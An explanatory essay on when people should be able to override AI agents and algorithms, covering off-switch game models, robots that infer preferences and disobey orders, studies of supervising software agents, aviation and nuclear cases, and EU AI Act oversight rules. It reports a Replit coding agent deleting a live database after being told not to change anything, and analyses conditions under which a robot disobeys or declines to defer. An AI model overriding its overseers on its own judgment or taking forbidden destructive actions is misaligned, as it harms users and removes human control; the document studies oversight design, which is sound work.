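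People may also catch errors in one direction but miss them in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

### The off-switch game

An agent can work exactly as designed and still do harm if its designers left out something people care about. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that allows for this possibility. Its goal is to do what a person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person, who knows what the action is worth to them, to allow it or switch the robot off.

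Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A perfect judge would allow the good action and block the harmful one, so waiting for that judge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability q. Blocking the good action loses 10 and allowing the harmful one loses 20, so:

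value of waiting = 9 − (0.9 × 10)q − (0.1 × 20)q = 9 − 11q

Suppose a robot's action is good 90 percent of the time, gaining 10 points, and harmful the rest of the time, losing 20. If the robot always acts, it gains 7 points on average. If it lets a person who is right 85 percent of the time block its actions, the average rises to 7.35, even though the person is a weaker judge. The person blocks more good actions than harmful ones, but avoiding a harmful action is worth twice as much as taking a good one. Deferring is better than always acting only if the person's error rate, q, is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. If a harmful action lost only 10 points, the limit would be 10 percent, and the person would have to be more accurate than the robot.

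The result also depends on whether the robot's beliefs are right. If the designers overlooked something and the true chance of harm is 0.3, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 7 − 13q. Deferring is then better than acting even if the person is wrong up to 46 percent of the time. But a robot that still believed the chance was 0.1 would stop deferring once the person's error rate reached 18 percent.

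Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If it were certain the action was worth 7, waiting for a fallible person could only reduce that value. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

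In the example, the person is equally likely to make either mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. At one setting of their formula, a person would block the +10 action 12 percent of the time but allow the −20 action only 2 percent of the time, and waiting would be worth about 7.9. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

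Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain about what people want than the evidence warrants, especially if it has many actions to choose from. Their proof assumes that there is only one decision to make, that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from whether they press the switch, and that waiting has no downside, which isn't true for a car about to hit something.

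### Treating an order as evidence

A robot could also learn from a person's orders without obeying all of them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a model in which a person who knows their own preferences gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. An obedient robot carries out every order, while an inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and does whatever serves that best, even if it means disobeying the latest order.

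If the inferring robot's model of the person is correct, the best such robot provably never does worse than the obedient one on average, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are right. The more mistakes the person makes, the more it can eventually gain over the obedient robot, though it learns more slowly because each order reveals less about what the person wants.

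A robot that can disobey may lose its advantage over an obedient one if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot considers time and battery use but not noise. Its owner keeps sending it the long way round to avoid waking a baby. The robot can't represent that reason, so it treats the detours as mistakes and takes the short route past the bedroom. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features still did better than an obedient one.

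A robot can check whether its model is missing features by obeying for a trial period. In the simulations, the robot followed the first ten orders and checked whether its model, given each order alone, would have led it to take the same action. If the actions often differed, the model was probably missing something, and the robot kept obeying. This improved the results of robots with missing features, and robots with complete models did as well as before.

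Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable. Their proofs assume that the person's preferences stay fixed and that each decision is independent of the last. If the person's preferences changed halfway through, the robot would see the person as making mistakes.

### When the person and the agent each know something

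The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has code that may delete a person's unwanted files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

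| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person doesn't know which kind of code it is. They should refuse on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2 on average. Always asking therefore has an average payoff of 1, while never asking can average at most 0.5.

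The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask before running modern code. This plan averages 1.75 per decision, because legacy code can do little harm and the person can still block modern code on version 1.0, where it would crash the computer. Requiring approval every time would lower that average by 0.75, and removing the person altogether would lower it by 1.25.

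Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, the best plan may divide the decisions between them. Giving the person more information can even mean the agent should ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person the exact version raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant then asks about one of the two types of code instead of both.

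These proofs assume that both sides want the same thing, that asking carries no penalty and that the person is rational. The best plans also require each side to know how the other will act. A less capable person would sometimes mistakenly approve modern code on version 1.0, which makes asking less valuable. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoffs may not include everything the person cares about. For example, a person who wants to approve every deletion would lose something under the plan that averages 1.75.

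### Correcting software agents

AI agents that write code or use a web browser often let people edit their plans, stop them or take over. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies have found agents achieve more with such help than alone. It cites tests of the systems Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, and a benchmark called Collaborative Gym in which both real and simulated users improved the results.

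All of those tests predate Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' February 2026 paper and used agents much weaker than those of late 2026. A stronger agent leaves a person fewer errors to correct and more good results to spoil, so these gains may not have lasted. But people also give stronger agents harder tasks, so the agents' failure rate in everyday use may not have fallen as much as their improvement would suggest.

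Even with the older agents, people missed many errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, which controls a web browser. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together gave a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at listing a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 at calculating what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the basket when there were only two. These figures don't show how the agent would have done alone.

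The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tried it found errors faster, but their judgments were hardly more accurate (g = 0.18). Such a small experiment could have missed a real improvement. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). In these studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

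A long task makes the faulty step harder to find. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people read the records of 1,140 failed runs and marked the earliest decisive error in each. At least 48 steps followed that error in half of the runs, and more than 100 followed it in 28 percent. The best automated method identified the exact step in 24.1 percent of runs. We don't know how often a busy supervisor would find that step, because the benchmark used the human labels as the correct answers.

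People agree more easily on whether a run failed than on where it went wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI independently judged whether agents had completed their tasks, and they agreed with each other on 89 to 99 percent of runs, depending on the agent. But *DoVer* (2025) describes a set of failed runs whose annotators had to discuss and settle disagreements about which step was faulty, and it treats 14 cases as still uncertain.

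Some disagreement about where a run failed is unavoidable because more than one answer may be reasonable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where a run first went wrong from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 5 and passes up a chance to check it at step 30. One reader may mark step 5, and another may mark step 30, where the agent could still have fixed the error. An override at either step might have prevented the failure.

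*AgenTracer* (2025) tests such corrections by re-simulating failed runs, changing each step in turn to find the earliest one whose correction leads to success. A software task is much easier to restart than a car journey. But another AI made the corrections, and re-simulating failed runs can't measure how often an intervention would have made a successful run fail.

To measure the net effect of human overrides, researchers would also need to re-simulate people's interventions in runs that were going well. None of the studies described here does this with people and a late-2026 agent, so they don't show whether human correction still improves the strongest agents.

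An override also requires a chance to intervene. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a business founder's live database after being told not to change anything, and the founder found out only afterwards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied 695 reported failures, including this one, in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). They conclude that what people can see, stop or undo depends on how much the agent does between people's chances to step in, not just on the underlying AI model.

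### Overriding as insurance

Keeping a person who can override an agent means accepting the harm from their mistaken overrides while the agent is working normally, in exchange for the harm their overrides prevent when it develops a fault.

Suppose the person's overrides lose 20 correct decisions per 1,000 in normal running, like those of the person who fixed 40 errors and spoiled 60 correct decisions. When the agent is faulty, the overrides save 280 per 1,000. If s is the share of batches of 1,000 decisions in which the agent is faulty, overriding breaks even when:

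280s = 20(1 − s), so s = 20 ÷ 300 = 1 ÷ 15

Overriding increases the number of correct decisions if more than one batch in 15 is faulty. If one in 10 is faulty, overriding loses 180 correct decisions and gains 280 over every ten batches. If one in 50 is faulty, it loses 980 and gains 280 over every 50 batches.

This treats all errors as equally bad. If preventing an error during a fault matters ten times as much as preventing an ordinary one, as it might if the error would delete a database, overriding helps on balance when more than one batch in 141 is faulty.

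The fault rate is hard to measure because faults should be rare. Even if an organisation checked every batch perfectly, it would need 44 faultless batches in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 15. At one batch a month, that would take more than three and a half years, and the agent would probably have changed by then. Real checks also miss faults. Allegheny County's tool gave wrong scores for some time before anyone found out.

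An organisation also cannot easily use a fault rate from somewhere else. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that technical faults like Allegheny County's are not unusual, but that organisations rarely disclose them. Public collections of incidents, such as those Wang and colleagues used, list reported failures but not the far more numerous times the same systems worked.

The person's performance during a fault matters just as much. Suppose the fault makes the agent wrong in 400 of 1,000 cases, and the person wrongly overturns 40 of the 600 correct decisions, the same proportion as in normal operation. The table shows how the result depends on the share of the agent's errors that the person catches.

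| Errors caught during the fault | Net decisions saved per 1,000 | Overriding pays if |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 280 | more than 1 batch in 15 is faulty |
| 40% | 120 | more than 1 batch in 7 is faulty |
| 10% | 0 | never |

The figure of 280 therefore assumes that the person catches 80 percent of errors during a fault, twice the 40 percent they catch in normal operation. They might do better during a fault because its errors are more obvious, as when a tool gives a very low score to a family with a long history of abuse. They might do worse if they have stopped checking after months of good results. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which supervision had lapsed while the agent was still working as expected.

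Performance in normal operation can't show which of these will happen. Waymo's operators prevented more than half of the contacts their cars would otherwise have had in 2019, but they had special training and their job was to watch for trouble. Experiments are also difficult because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, it would be unethical to deliberately give child-welfare workers wrong scores.

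## Rules that reduce the cost of overrides

An organisation that lets a person override an agent as a safeguard against faults can still try to reduce the performance lost to bad overrides. The net effect of overrides per decision is e·h·B − (1 − e)·f·C, where e is the agent's error rate, h is the share of its errors that the person corrects, f is the share of its correct decisions that the person overturns, B is the benefit of a correction and C is the loss from a new error. Most rules are meant to lower f or C, but they tend to lower h or B too, because a restriction that blocks bad overrides usually blocks some good ones.

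### Limiting the size of a change

One rule lets people change an agent's forecasts, but only slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested this rule in four experiments. In the first, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

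Some participants had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own, and 32 percent chose the model. When people could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and they made smaller errors as a result. A third experiment, with 816 people online, varied the limit on adjustments.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change made |
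|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

People wanted some control over the forecasts but hardly cared how much. All three groups that could adjust them were more accurate than the group that couldn't.

A cap mainly lowers C, since a change of at most 2 percentiles can't add more than 2 percentiles to the error. But accuracy improved because people used the model, not because their adjustments helped. In the first round of the fourth experiment, when nobody could opt out, people who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged made the smallest errors. People who could change the forecasts freely made significantly larger errors, and people with a 10-percentile cap fell in between. An employer who can require staff to use a model therefore has less reason to allow small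 changes than one whose staff can ignore it.

In the second round, people could choose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them or rely on their own. Those offered capped adjustments made smaller errors than those offered unlimited ones, and about as many of them chose to adjust. Adjusting forecasts in the first round also made people more willing to use the model unchanged. Of those who had adjusted, 30 percent now chose to do so, compared with 12 percent of those who had not.

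The cap prevents large corrections. That did no harm here because the model already used every fact the participants had. But suppose a shop's forecast is 100 units, and the manager knows that a school is about to order 60 more. The right forecast is 160, but under a cap of 10 the manager could raise it only to 110. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced error and their small ones didn't help. A cap would have blocked the adjustments that helped those companies.

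Limiting the number of changes instead of their size would still allow the school's order. Dietvorst and colleagues tested such a rule by letting people replace any 10 of 20 forecasts. This rule made the model just as popular, but in their second experiment, with 1,040 people, it didn't improve accuracy over the all-or-nothing choice. Those participants had no private information either, so the rule still needs to be tested with people who do.

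Neither kind of limit is much use for a yes-or-no decision made once. A judge can't detain a defendant slightly.

### Limiting the cases or the people

An organisation can also allow overrides only where people have been shown to add information. The car-parts retailer, for example, could have followed its buyers' overrides on new parts and ignored the rest. This lowers f to zero wherever overrides are banned, but also lowers h to zero. If a manufacturer recalled an old part, the buyer who heard about it first could not respond with an override.

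Restricting overrides to people with a good record is harder, because one person's record contains little evidence. Suppose a manager wants to find people whose overrides are right more than half the time, which is the break-even point when all errors are equally bad. The manager accepts a 5 percent risk of approving someone who only breaks even. The table shows roughly how many overrides a person needs for an 80 percent chance of being approved.

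| Share of the person's overrides that are right | Overrides needed | Decisions needed if they override 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 6,200 |
| 60% | 150 | 1,500 |
| 70% | 40 | 400 |

The bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied handled an average of about 610 cases each over three and a half years and overrode the algorithm in about 110 of them. More than half of those overrides were detentions, so nobody could see what the defendants would have done if released. That left few outcomes per judge to evaluate, which is probably why the researchers could assess the judges only in groups.

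People can also pass this test by luck. If 60 people who only break even take it, about three will pass. A second test on later decisions would remove most of them, but testing would then take twice as long, and the agent may have changed by the end. Success at correcting last year's agent may not predict success with this year's if it makes half as many errors.

An organisation can learn which kinds of case benefit from overrides faster than it can learn which people override well, because it can pool everyone's overrides. If fifty buyers each override 20 recommendations on new parts, the organisation has 1,000 overrides to learn from. It therefore seems sensible to start by restricting which kinds of case people can override, and to restrict who can override only where each person makes a great many decisions with visible outcomes.

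A rule based on records also shuts out newcomers, who can't build a record if they aren't allowed to override. The organisation could let them write down what they would have done while the agent's decision stands, but it would lose their corrections in the meantime, including any that would have revealed a new fault.

### Designing recommendations around people's responses

A recommendation to hire an applicant has no effect if the manager ignores it or would have hired the applicant anyway. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) therefore judge a recommendation by what happens when it changes a decision.

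In their experiment, 1,083 people each made 25 decisions about invented job applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60 percent of applicants for sales jobs and 40 percent of applicants for communications jobs. Either the job or the personality type alone was enough to decide correctly 76 percent of the time.

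The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of its applicants were good. The "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of this calculation because people were expected to hire them whatever it recommended. The two differed only on type E, which the complementary algorithm recommended rejecting. Two further versions gave no advice on types B and C.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Departures from the advice |
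|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, with some advice withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, with some advice withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

People overrode the complementary algorithm more often than the predictive one, and they made better decisions with it. Most of its mistakes were about engineers, and people could easily spot those mistakes.

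This rule raises h, but it may also raise e. If everyone had followed the recommendations, the complementary ones could not have beaten the predictive ones, which were the best an algorithm could make alone. Comparing the overrides with the redesigned algorithm alone would therefore overstate their benefit. The fairer comparison is with the 76 percent that the best algorithm could achieve alone, which the team beat by more than five points.

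Complementary recommendations give up protection against inattention, because a tired recruiter who accepted all of them would turn away good engineers. The participants were also unusually well prepared. They could consult a chart showing how job and personality type determined ability, and about 35 percent of the people who began the survey could not take part because they failed a comprehension test. A real employer would have to find out which recommendations managers follow, and this could change as soon as the algorithm changed.

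### Giving the machine precedence

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a controller in Zurich, working alone and moving between two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

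The Boeing's crew followed their system's instruction to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that their system's instruction was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the systems issued their instructions.

Both crews were following their training. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller, while the Boeing operator's manual gave priority to the collision-avoidance system. The German investigators recommended that the system's instructions take priority everywhere. Swiss pilots, for example, must now obey them at once even if they contradict the controller, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from BAZL, the Swiss aviation regulator.

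Precedence is meant to lower f to zero, but it also lowers h to zero. That tradeoff is worthwhile when a person has half a minute and little chance of catching a real error. The systems also choose opposite directions for the two aircraft, so a pilot who disobeys can spoil the other pilot's correct response. The rule gives up protection against wrong instructions, which can occur if the other aircraft's equipment transmits the wrong altitude.

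Pilots don't always follow instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to check compliance with 1,176 of these instructions. Their related article, *What's Going On Up There?*, classifies only 38 percent as followed. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the controllers' association IFATCA, reports that pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34 percent of cases.

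Those figures probably exaggerate the disobedience, because the standard method checks the aircraft only eight seconds after the instruction. Michalski and Drozdowski calculate that a pilot in level flight who takes the expected five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, and so narrowly fails the check. Some aircraft counted as going the wrong way may still have been reversing an earlier climb. Compliance was much better after 12 seconds, but pilots were still not following almost a third of the instructions correctly.

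The radar data can't show why. Aircraft whose pilots complied passed each other with more vertical separation, but FlightGlobal reports that dangerous cases were too rare for statistically significant conclusions about safety. A written rule evidently doesn't eliminate overrides, and Airbus now offers an autopilot function that can fly the manoeuvre itself.

### Giving people time

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but within minutes the operators cut back their flow because an instrument showed a high water level and they had been trained not to overfill the system. About half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency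 cooling on.

Some later reactors need no operator action for a set period after an accident. Westinghouse, for example, designed its AP1000 to keep the core cool for 72 hours without intervention. Extra time should raise h and lower f, since people tend to decide better when they aren't rushed, as participants did in the simulated drives.

But operators can still intervene when a design doesn't require them to. The operators at Three Mile Island didn't need to touch the emergency pumps, but they did. A grace period prevents that kind of mistake only if operators trust the automatic system enough to wait, or if a rule forbids them to interfere. A strict ban would also prevent useful interventions. More than two hours into the accident, the operators stopped the leak by closing a second valve.

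There also has to be enough time to decide. A reactor's designers can provide three days of cooling, but a driver has to decide almost immediately whether to brake.

### Letting people stop the machine but not steer it

Someone overriding an agent has to recognise that its action is probably bad, but only has to find a better one if they replace the action instead of just stopping the agent.

When a person doubts an agent's action, stopping it can be better than either allowing it or replacing it. Suppose the action gains 10 points if it is good and loses 20 if it is harmful, and the person thinks the two are equally likely. Allowing the action is worth −5 on average, and stopping it safely is worth 0. Now suppose only one action is good and any other loses 20 points. If the agent missed the good action, the person would find it half the time. Replacing the agent's action is then worth −12.5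 on average, because the person would replace it even when it was the good one.

With these numbers, stopping the agent is better than letting it act once the chance of harm exceeds one in three. Replacing the action requires a chance above two in three. Limiting people to stopping the agent lowers C, because a needless stop loses 10 points while a mistaken replacement loses 30. It also lowers B, because a stop avoids the harm but doesn't achieve the action's purpose.

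The calculation changes if stopping is dangerous. If a stop loses 15 points, the chance of harm has to exceed 83 percent before stopping is worthwhile. Halting a car in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than letting it carry on imperfectly, and an aircraft can't halt in flight. The operators at Three Mile Island were restricting a machine, not steering it, when they cut back the reactor's cooling, but this was dangerous because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Before giving anyone a stop button, designers need to know what state the system will be in after someone presses it.

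Rules can also limit a person's authority to giving advice. Waymo's remote staff can suggest a path, but the car can reject it. Rejecting bad advice lowers f, while rejecting good advice lowers h.

A person who can veto an agent's plans can also use vetoes to choose its action, by rejecting plans until the agent proposes the one they want. The rule may therefore need a limit on repeated vetoes.

### What European law requires

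The EU's AI Act limits how far an organisation can restrict overrides. Under the official text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

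High-risk uses include many decisions about employment, credit and justice. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate" and only to the people assigned to oversight, so an employer could probably still reserve overrides for trained staff with good records. A cap on how far anyone could change an output seems harder to reconcile with a right to reverse it. Authority only to stop a system also seems insufficient in most cases, because the article lists overriding and stopping separately.

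The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on a camera feed. Generally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, border control and asylum. Suppose each person catches 70 percent of false matches and wrongly rejects 10 percent of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both to confirm a match raises h from 70 to 91 percent but also raises f from 10 to 19 percent, which is worthwhile if a false match could lead to an innocent person being detained.

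These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

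### Green's criticism of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. Worse, in Green's view, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and lets them blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using it is appropriate and that its form of oversight works, and submit both claims to public review.

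One reply to Green's objection is that the AI Act requires more than the presence of a human overseer. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) interprets the Act's article on oversight as requiring a real ability to override. But Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that a regulator can check procedures such as training far more easily than that ability. Much of Green's objection therefore stands, since an organisation could complete all the paperwork and still have overseers who override the system in the wrong cases.

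Another reply is that average accuracy is the wrong test. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a person who usually lowers accuracy may still prevent a disaster when the agent fails. The hotline workers in Allegheny County often investigated the right families when a fault made the scores too low. This is a good argument for keeping the power to override, but it doesn't show that any particular overseer would notice a fault.

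Under Green's proposal, an agency could keep the power to override while having to publish evidence of how well its staff use it. That evidence could include their performance on cases with planted errors, where such a test would be safe. Article 14 doesn't require this evidence.
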